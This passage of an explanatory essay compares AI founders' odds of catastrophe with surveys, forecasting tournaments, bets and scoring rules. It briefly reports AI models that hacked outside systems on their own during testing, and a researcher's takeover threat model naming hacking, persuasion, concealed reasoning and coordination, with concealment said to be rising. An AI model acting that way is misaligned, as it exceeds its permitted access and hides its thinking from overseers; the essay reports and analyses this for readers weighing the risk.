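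Selection also happens inside companies. Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. When people like Coxon leave, the remaining staff are more comfortable with the work, and their chief executive hears fewer objections to his stated odds.

### How far to adjust a figure

Adding 12 points makes no sense for someone who puts the danger at 2 percent, so it is better to multiply the odds of danger. Shah's range of 80 to 95 percent safe is a rough guide to the size of people's errors. It puts his odds of danger between roughly half and double their central value. If people's errors have a spread of that size, the most hopeful of five people will understate the odds of danger by a factor of a little over two. Because founders share some of their mistakes, selection can justify at most about doubling the odds.

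For a founder who entered the business out of optimism, doubling the odds turns a 20 percent danger into 33 percent and a 10 percent danger into 18. Musk has founded companies partly out of fear of other people's AI, so his figures deserve a smaller correction. If Amodei's figure needs correcting at all, it should go down, and halving the odds would turn his 25 percent into 14. Huang's zero does not change. Mistaking a speaker's odds of catastrophe for odds of extinction makes a bigger difference than any of these corrections, since the two differ by a factor of five for Ana.

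Motives that affect what founders say call for a different correction, because they make a statement weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose a reader thinks a founder is equally likely to privately see a large danger or a small one. Suppose also that founders who see a small danger sound reassuring 90 percent of the time, and that those who see a large one still do so 60 percent of the time, for the reason Coxon gave. A reassuring interview then lowers the chance that the founder privately sees a large danger only from 50 percent to 40, while an alarming one raises it to 80. If alarm is also good for business, and founders who see a small danger sound alarming 30 percent of the time instead of 10, an alarming interview raises the chance only to 57 percent. The reader should learn less from a speaker with something to gain, but has no reason to believe the opposite of what the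 speaker says.

People profit both from predicting that AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2030 and from predicting that it won't. One of these predictions must be true, so a profit motive isn't enough to refute a prediction. Cigarette companies had an obvious motive for their false claims about smoking, but doctors proved them wrong by counting lung cancer deaths among smokers and non-smokers.

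## Why the numbers are hard to check

A founder's odds on superintelligence concern one event, so even after the outcome is known, people will have little basis for saying whose odds were best. Doctors, by contrast, could prove the cigarette companies wrong because they had thousands of deaths to count.

### What a single outcome can show

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score for one forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. If superintelligence goes safely, someone who said 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and someone who said 99 percent scores 0.0001. If it ends in catastrophe, they score 0.64 and about 0.98.

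Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they believe. Suppose a founder privately gives a safe transition the probability q and announces p. The founder's expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

A founder's expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated probability matches the one the founder believes. A founder who believes 80 percent expects a score of 0.16 by saying so and about 0.20 by saying 99 percent, because the exaggeration is penalized heavily in the one case in five that goes badly.

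After a safe transition, the 99 percent speaker's score would be 400 times smaller than the 80 percent speaker's, which makes the outcome look far more decisive than it is. To decide whom to believe, a reader should compare the probabilities the two speakers gave to the actual outcome. A safe outcome favors the 99 percent speaker by a factor of only about 1.24 (0.99 divided by 0.80). A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then give the 99 percent speaker a 55 percent chance of being right.

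| Stated chance of a safe outcome | Brier score if safe | Brier score if catastrophe | Factor by which a safe outcome favors the 99% speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 20 |

A safe outcome would be strong evidence only against the views of people who were close to certain of disaster, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, and only if someone had built superintelligence with methods like today's. It could hardly separate the founders' estimates, since it would be only 1.07 times as likely under Musk's 80 percent as under Amodei's 75 percent.

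It would take about fourteen safe transitions in a row for the evidence to favor a 99 percent estimate over an 80 percent estimate by 20 to 1. Alexey Lukatsky, a security consultant, made a similar point about Musk's 10 to 20 percent. RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»* reports him saying that nobody has a set of 100 earlier civilizations that created AGI, 17 of which perished.

### When nobody can declare a result

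A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than a safe outcome. It would favor the speaker who said 80 percent over the one who said 99 percent by 20 to 1, because they gave catastrophe probabilities of 20 percent and 1 percent. But nobody could use that evidence if the catastrophe were extinction.

This also removes the reason to be honest. A founder who cares only about looking good to survivors can ignore the second half of the formula, which covers extinction, because nobody would be left to read the score. What remains is q(1 − p)², which is lowest when p is 1, whatever the founder believes. The safest public forecast for a founder's reputation is therefore a zero chance of extinction. Huang may sincerely believe his 0 percent, but it could not embarrass him even if he privately thought the risk was 30 percent.

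Survivors could check a forecast of a lesser catastrophe, but only if they agreed on whether it had happened. Suppose that by 2040 AI systems run most companies and government departments, people live comfortably, and officials still have the legal power to overrule the systems but never use it. Musk could say that the good outcome he predicted had arrived. Altman could say that people had handed over the future and could not take it back, which is one of the two disasters he described. There might also be no single day on which control changed hands, in which case nobody could say whether it had happened by a given deadline.

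### Bets on catastrophe

A bet that pays out after extinction is worthless to the winner. In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a way around this. *Betting on bad futures*, a post on LessWrong, explains it with Alice, who thinks the world will end in a year, and Bob, who doesn't. Bob pays Alice now, and she has a year to spend the money. If the world survives, she pays him back more than he gave her.

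Ignoring interest, the fair repayment on 100 dollars is 100 / (1 − p), where p is the chance that the money never has to be repaid. If Alice thinks that chance is 20 percent, she should be willing to promise any repayment below 125 dollars, because 80 percent of 125 is 100. If Bob thinks it is zero, he should be willing to accept any repayment above 100 dollars.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky will owe him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, the bet is fair if the risk is 50 percent.

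Over thirteen years, though, interest matters a lot. At 5.5 percent a year above inflation, 100 dollars doubles in that time, so Caplan regards the wager mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay below that. At 2 percent, 100 dollars grows to about 129, and the terms are fair if the risk is about 35 percent. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 8 percent above inflation should take the deal even if he sees no danger. Yudkowsky's acceptance therefore doesn't reveal his probability. He also had a motive unrelated to the odds. Caplan had won all his public bets, and Yudkowsky had him announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to keep the world from ending.

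The two men had to be far more precise in their 100-dollar bet than founders are in interviews. Under its terms, the world has not ended if "biological humans" are still running around on the surface of the Earth, so Caplan would win if people survived but permanently lost control. He would also win if someone who controlled an AI deliberately used it to end the world. A third party they both accept settles ambiguous cases, and the terms rule out the argument that everyone has been living in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

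In 2026 Greg Colburn accepted the same terms with less than four years to run. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colburn 250 dollars and will get back 500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. Interest explains much less of this bet than of the 2017 bet. At 2 percent a year, the terms are fair only if the risk of extinction by 2030 is about 46 percent. The bet is therefore better evidence that the person taking the money is alarmed, although someone might accept a small loss to make a point.

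Caplan also argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow as much as they could and enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly sure the world will end soon, but a weak one to someone with Musk's odds. A 20 percent risk spread over ten years justifies paying only a little over two percentage points a year in extra interest, and most people can't borrow cheaply enough to profit from that. A worried person might also prefer to spend money on reducing the danger.

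Founders' investments reveal little about their odds. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether it still makes sense to save for a pension. In most cases it does, because a 10 percent chance that nobody will live to draw the pension reduces its expected value by only a tenth. Similarly, a data center pays its owner only if the world survives, and a founder who gives that a 75 percent chance may build one as eagerly as a founder who gives it 99 percent. Bets are also a poor way to tell small risks apart. If someone takes 100 dollars now and repays it only if the world survives, the fair repayment is about 101 dollars at a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and 105 at 5 percent, a difference that a small change in interest rates would swamp.

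Bettors can wager on events short of extinction, but then they need a judge. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for good or ill. Karnofsky wins 5,000 dollars if by the end of 2044 there has been a year in which it is plausible, "according to Bryan Caplan", that one of several dramatic changes happened. One condition concerns the size of the world economy, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky evidently trusts Caplan to rule against himself, but competing founders would have trouble finding a judge they all trusted that much.

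### Track records on nearer questions

Even if nobody can score the long-run forecast, people can check how the same forecasters did on questions that have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered both short-run questions and questions about human extinction. By the time of its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

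The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
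| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a factor of 3.7, while a safe transition would favor the 99 percent speaker over the 80 percent speaker by a factor of only about 1.24. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. They aren't, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them, but they are still good evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

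The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the short-run questions with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants disagreed about how dangerous the century would be. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

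There are reasons to be cautious about that result. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so differences in skill couldn't explain much. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a simple algorithm that predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Expecting little change is useful on such questions, but it could be disastrous on questions about superintelligence, which matters because it would break with the past.

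More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

Founders predicted recent AI progress better than AI researchers, superforecasters or the general public, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. His article *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 24, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and Todd suggests that listeners should have read their "six months" as six to 18 months.

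Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. He had set his early forecasts about halfway between a slower old trend and a faster new one, and the faster trend continued.

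*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, is much harsher on founders. As of August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, three of them by founders. Amodei had expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025, Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete.

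The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. A scorecard that records only hits and misses counts a forecast that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd treats it as nearly right. The site also chooses what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Todd's method seems better for comparing groups, but he scored a period when progress sped up, which makes people who always say "soon" look good. Most of the forecasts also depended on the same trend, so eighteen months of fast progress is closer to one test than to dozens.

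### Progress and safety are different subjects

Even an excellent record of predicting AI progress might not carry over to safety. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks people in the industry have clearly been right about the first, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that GDP and employment have barely changed, and says he and most other forecasters expected this. So people can be right about what AI can do and wrong about how it will affect society, even when both are fairly easy to measure.

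Founders also have advantages in predicting AI progress that don't help them predict whether superintelligence will go safely. A chief executive who says what AI will do in six months has often seen an unreleased model do part of it, and decides how much the company will spend on the rest. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and whether it goes safely also depends on rival companies, on governments, and on whether training that works on weaker systems will still work on one that can outwit its trainers. Founders can learn from mistakes in their progress forecasts because new scores come out every few months, but the most serious safety mistake may happen only once, with no chance to learn from it.

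Even if forecasting skill did carry over, it would not clearly favor the founders' odds over their critics'. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. One of the scenario's two endings is human extinction. Huang and Kokotajlo both expected AI to improve quickly, but they disagree almost completely about what the result will be.

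### Whether the figure moves with the evidence

A founder's number is more likely to rest on reasons if the founder revises it in response to events, and there were several to respond to in 2026. In July, an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own. Within a few weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had also carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The table compares what four founders said in September 2026 or later with what they had said before.

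| Founder | Earlier | September 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10–20% (March 2025); "not zero" (July 2026) | 10% risk of "being replaced" |
| Amodei | 25% (September 2025) | "not all that high", depending on the path |
| Altman | "very low" (July 2026) | No estimate |
| Huang | Takeover "extremely unlikely" (December 2025) | 0% through 2030 |

None of the four gave a higher figure in these later remarks. Musk's "not zero" can't be a response to the Hugging Face attack, because he recorded that interview before OpenAI disclosed the attack, as CursDeGuvernare notes. The 10 percent he gave in September came afterwards and was at the bottom of his old range. In early December, according to Vedomosti's *Маск: всегда сохраняется риск уничтожения человечества* (2026), he said there is always some risk that a natural disaster, a world war or AI could bring humanity to the brink of extinction.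 That remark doesn't show whether he thought the risk from AI had changed.

The founders changed their policy positions much more than their numbers, and they may never have acted on the numbers. Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slowdown, and he described the "exponential" pace of progress as a "warning sign" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Musk and Altman backed him, and Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

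A founder may have good reason to keep the same figure after an alarming incident. Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks that an incident like the Hugging Face attack had a 90 percent chance of happening in worlds headed for catastrophe and a 60 percent chance in the others. Bayes' theorem then raises the figure to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27 percent. If the founder thought such incidents equally likely in both kinds of world, the figure should not change. If early accidents frighten people into taking care, they might be more common in the worlds that turn out well. With a 60 percent chance in worlds headed for catastrophe and 90 percent in the others, the figure falls to about 14 percent.

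An observer can't tell which of these a founder believes, so the founder can defend almost any reaction afterwards. Founders could fix this by saying in advance what would change their minds. Someone might announce that the figure will rise from 20 to 30 percent if a model under test attacks outside systems within the next year, and fall to 15 if none does. These numbers are consistent if the founder gives the attack a one-in-three chance, because a third of 30 plus two-thirds of 15 is 20. Christiano came closer to this than the founders did. He told Patel which results had changed his view of how fast AI could advance, though he too named them only afterwards.

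### Answers that arrive too late

Irving (2026), a safety researcher, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in his *Time* essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. He gives it to show that several fundamental disputes about AI remain open, and he expects that evidence won't settle them before it is too late to change course. He believes people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

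He had explained the number a few weeks earlier, in remarks that Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* gives in Russian translation. He said that some years ago he had settled on a range of 10 to 90 percent and could not narrow it, and that he later decided the honest thing was to take the middle, 50 percent. He does not expect the figure to fall below 10 or rise above 90 before humanity either survives or doesn't. Moving from 50 to 90 percent would take evidence that favors catastrophe by 9 to 1, so he is predicting that nothing people learn beforehand will add up to stronger evidence than that in either direction.

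Lohn's way of accounting for ignorance fits this almost exactly. A tenth of Irving's belief is committed to catastrophe, a tenth to survival, and the remaining eight-tenths is ignorance. Dividing the first share by the sum of the first two gives 50 percent. A weakness of this method is that the middle of a very wide range is always near 50. Hinton thought the risk was very likely between 1 and 99 percent, and he would also have reached 50 percent if he had used the middle of that range instead of his colleagues' opinions. Irving has thought about the question for almost a decade, and his 50 percent is best understood as a statement that he doesn't know.

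His case for a pause doesn't depend on the exact number. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the essay, he argues that an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Companies deliberately train models in very similar skills, and he thinks concealment is becoming more common in the most capable models. Someone who accepted this and put the risk at 10 percent would still have a strong reason to act.

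Irving may be too pessimistic about what people can learn about AI capabilities. Researchers argued for years about how soon AI would do original mathematics, and that dispute ended within two years of the survey in which they guessed 2054. People can see a capability when a model first uses it. His pessimism seems justified about whether a system will keep the values it learned in training after it becomes able to overpower its trainers. That is harder to test, because any test on a weaker system is done before it has that ability.

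Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws the opposite lesson from the same disagreement. She wrote that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", and she infers that we can learn little about the world from them. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want. She is right that widely scattered guesses can't all be accurate and that most of them must reflect something other than evidence, but the danger could still be large even if nobody knows how to estimate it.

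The nearest tests will come around the end of the decade. Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky and Colburn are due on January 1, 2030, the tournament's next questions resolve that year, and Huang's 0 percent estimate covers the period through the end of 2030. Irving's decisive period of two to ten years began in October 2026, so it could end before any of these results arrive. Even if it lasts ten years, about a third of it will be over by then. If humanity survives to 2030, that will match what most people who fear extinction already expected.

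## How founders' numbers compare with surveys and forecasting tournaments

Nobody can yet tell how accurate a founder's odds are, but readers can compare them with other informed people's estimates. Researchers have asked AI scientists, superforecasters and the public about AI catastrophe. Typical answers range from a fraction of 1 percent to about 50 percent, partly because the questions differed.

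### The survey of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Shah, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which went to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. The survey reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. Grace's team randomly assigned respondents to different questions about extinction. Everyone also answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of very capable AI would be. The table shows the 2023 results.

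| Event | Condition or deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | AI exists that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

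The second event is a special case of the first, because people can lose control of advanced AI only if someone has built it. It therefore cannot be more likely than the first, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should hold much the same views. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

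In the last row, the mean fell to 9 percent, although both changes to the question should have raised it. Respondents had to assume that the powerful AI exists, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. They also had to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and they probably gave less to the worst outcome because they had to leave room for the others. Musk and Amodei did not have to divide their odds this way. Of the researchers, 64 percent gave some probability to both extremes, and 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least 5 percent to an extremely bad result, so many researchers are both hopeful and alarmed, as some founders are.

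Grace and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found a much larger wording effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Interviewers ask founders for a percentage without offering examples, which makes 10 or 20 seem small. A founder who had just heard the odds of dying in a plane crash might give a lower percentage.

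Grace's team ran the newest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team contacted 19,874 people, about 10 percent of whom answered, and analyzed 1,580 responses. On the first question in the table, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

Researchers' median estimate of the danger doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose by only about two points. People like round numbers, and few choose anything between 5 and 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of them change their answers. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent in the new wave. If that share had been 49 percent, the median would have stayed below 10.

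### Median and mean

If nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 percent, the median, or middle answer, is 5 percent and the mean is 16.4. The first question in 2023 had almost exactly the same median and mean, also because most people gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of the real answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

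If the most worried of the nine raised her answer from 70 percent to 99.99 percent, the figure Axios attributes to AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the mean would rise to almost 20 percent and the median would not change.

The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is better for someone who has to act on the answers and thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right, because that person should weight them equally. But the mean depends heavily on the few highest answers, and some people who say 50 percent may only mean that they have no idea. A journalist who writes that researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction is reporting the median of a group that disagrees enormously, and is leaving out disempowerment, which the estimate also covered.

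### Who answers

Of the people Grace's team contacted, five in six did not reply in 2023 and nine in ten did not in 2024. Critics think the results overstate the danger, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. One possible reason is that worried people may be more likely to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano estimated that if people who put the risk at 10 percent or more were three times as likely to respond as others, they would make up about 20 percent of the field, even though they were 40 percent of respondents.

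The same calculation for the newest wave lowers 51 percent to about 26. But if the unworried were three times as likely to respond, 51 percent would rise to about 76. Grace's team tried to prevent bias in either direction by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and paying people 50 dollars to take part. They also looked for signs of bias in the 2023 answers and found none that would change the results much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. People who never reply to surveys may still differ in some way that nobody has measured.

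*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of Grace's first question beforehand. Their mean was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which probably raised the answers, but much of the difference must come from who chose to attend.

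### The persuasion tournament

Surveys record what people think before they debate an issue with others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose short-run forecasts the previous section described, 169 superforecasters and experts debated their forecasts over four months. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

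A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives each group's median probability for disasters caused by AI.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
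| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups put the odds of extinction at a quarter or less of the odds of catastrophe, so they expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

The organizers hoped to combine experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill into a shared estimate, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups remained far apart despite months of discussion and prizes for being persuasive. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups have been about equally accurate so far, so their track records don't show whose estimate to trust.

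The institute then ran a smaller project, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two sides looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but learning the answer to even one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

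The skeptics and the concerned group were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon things could go badly. Founders who give no deadline leave out this timing, so a skeptic who says 0.12 percent for this century and a founder who says 20 percent might agree about the long run.

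### The expert panel

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. In the ninth round, held from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists were given the tournament's catastrophe question under two scenarios for the pace of AI progress. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

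The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Founders mostly expect rapid progress, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. Two people who accept every figure in the table and agree that progress will be either slow or rapid can still give odds that differ by a factor of three, depending on how likely they think rapid progress is. Someone 90 percent sure of rapid progress should put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 9.2 percent, and someone 10 percent sure should put it at 2.8 percent.

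The panel seems to underestimate how fast AI is progressing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the previous round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

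The odds also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. The same panel's threshold was the death of 10 percent of humanity, or over 800 million people. For a much lower threshold, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes 100 billion dollars of damage, its experts gave a 62 percent chance by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts revised their answers over three rounds, counted a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as catastrophic, a standard Hurricane Katrina met through its financial losses. The study's experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that level by 2030 if nothing changed.

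It is easy to mistake one quantity for another, as the institute did when it first reported the panel's early results. It had asked experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. It reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. But a forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate, and expected 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23 percent. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

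### Metaculus

Anyone can register on the forecasting site Metaculus and post a probability. One of its questions matches the idea of a safe transition more closely than any question in the surveys. *Will there be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human* (2020) stood at 50.8 percent in a 2025 snapshot, with 415 forecasters. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 22 to 70 percent. When 387 people had answered, the figure was 50 percent.

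Musk's 80 percent is much more optimistic than that crowd's forecast. But the question closes in 2300, so today's forecasters will not live to see their forecasts scored, and "positive" is as open to interpretation as "really, really well".

A second question shows that "not positive" need not mean extinction. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks forecasters to choose among five futures for 2050 that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped to define. They gave 47 percent to the two good futures and 41 percent to the two bad ones, including 18.1 percent for "Paperclipalypse", in which AI destroys humanity. They gave the remaining 12 percent to a future in which AI progress fizzles out.

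### The public and laboratory staff

Polls of the public usually offer answers in words instead of percentages. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That figure is a share of people and doesn't directly measure the odds they had in mind. The public's average would be at least 26.5 percent if everyone in that group meant at least 50 percent, but plenty of people call a one-in-five chance "somewhat likely", so that minimum is uncertain.

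The LEAP panel's answers are a reason to doubt that the public meant 50 percent. Its members of the public gave a 35 percent chance that an AI event will kill 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. That would be a strangely low estimate from people who thought AI would probably destroy humanity. The two samples differ, and YouGov set no deadline, but many people probably used "likely" to express worry.

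Survey results also vary on milder questions, depending on who runs the survey and how. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 17 percent of American adults and 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. LEAP asked about the same country and period in 2026 and got 42 percent from the public and 57.5 percent from experts. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 10 percent of the public and 33 percent of practitioners took a favorable view of AI's long-term impact. In all three surveys, experts or practitioners were more hopeful than the public.

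Nobody has published a representative survey of staff at the leading laboratories, whose views would be the most natural comparison with a founder's. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented.

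The staff figures in the news differ in their time frames and conditions as well as their size. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent covers the next decade. Irving gave 50 percent, with no deadline, in the interview cited there. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could believe that such a slowdown is likely and have a lower overall estimate than Irving.

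### The figures side by side

The next table sets four founders' remarks beside the collective estimates. For the groups, the figures are medians unless the table says otherwise.

| Who answered | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, on a podcast, Feb. 2025 | 20% | "annihilation" | None | None stated |
| Musk, on Chinese television, Sept. 2026 | 10% | "being replaced" | None | None stated |
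| Amodei, on stage, Sept. 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Huang, on television, Sept. 2026 | 0% | The end of the world | 2030 | None |
| AI researchers, Dec. 2024 | 10% (mean 18.3%) | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None |
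| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | 10% | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | 2% | The same | 2100 | Slow progress by 2030 |
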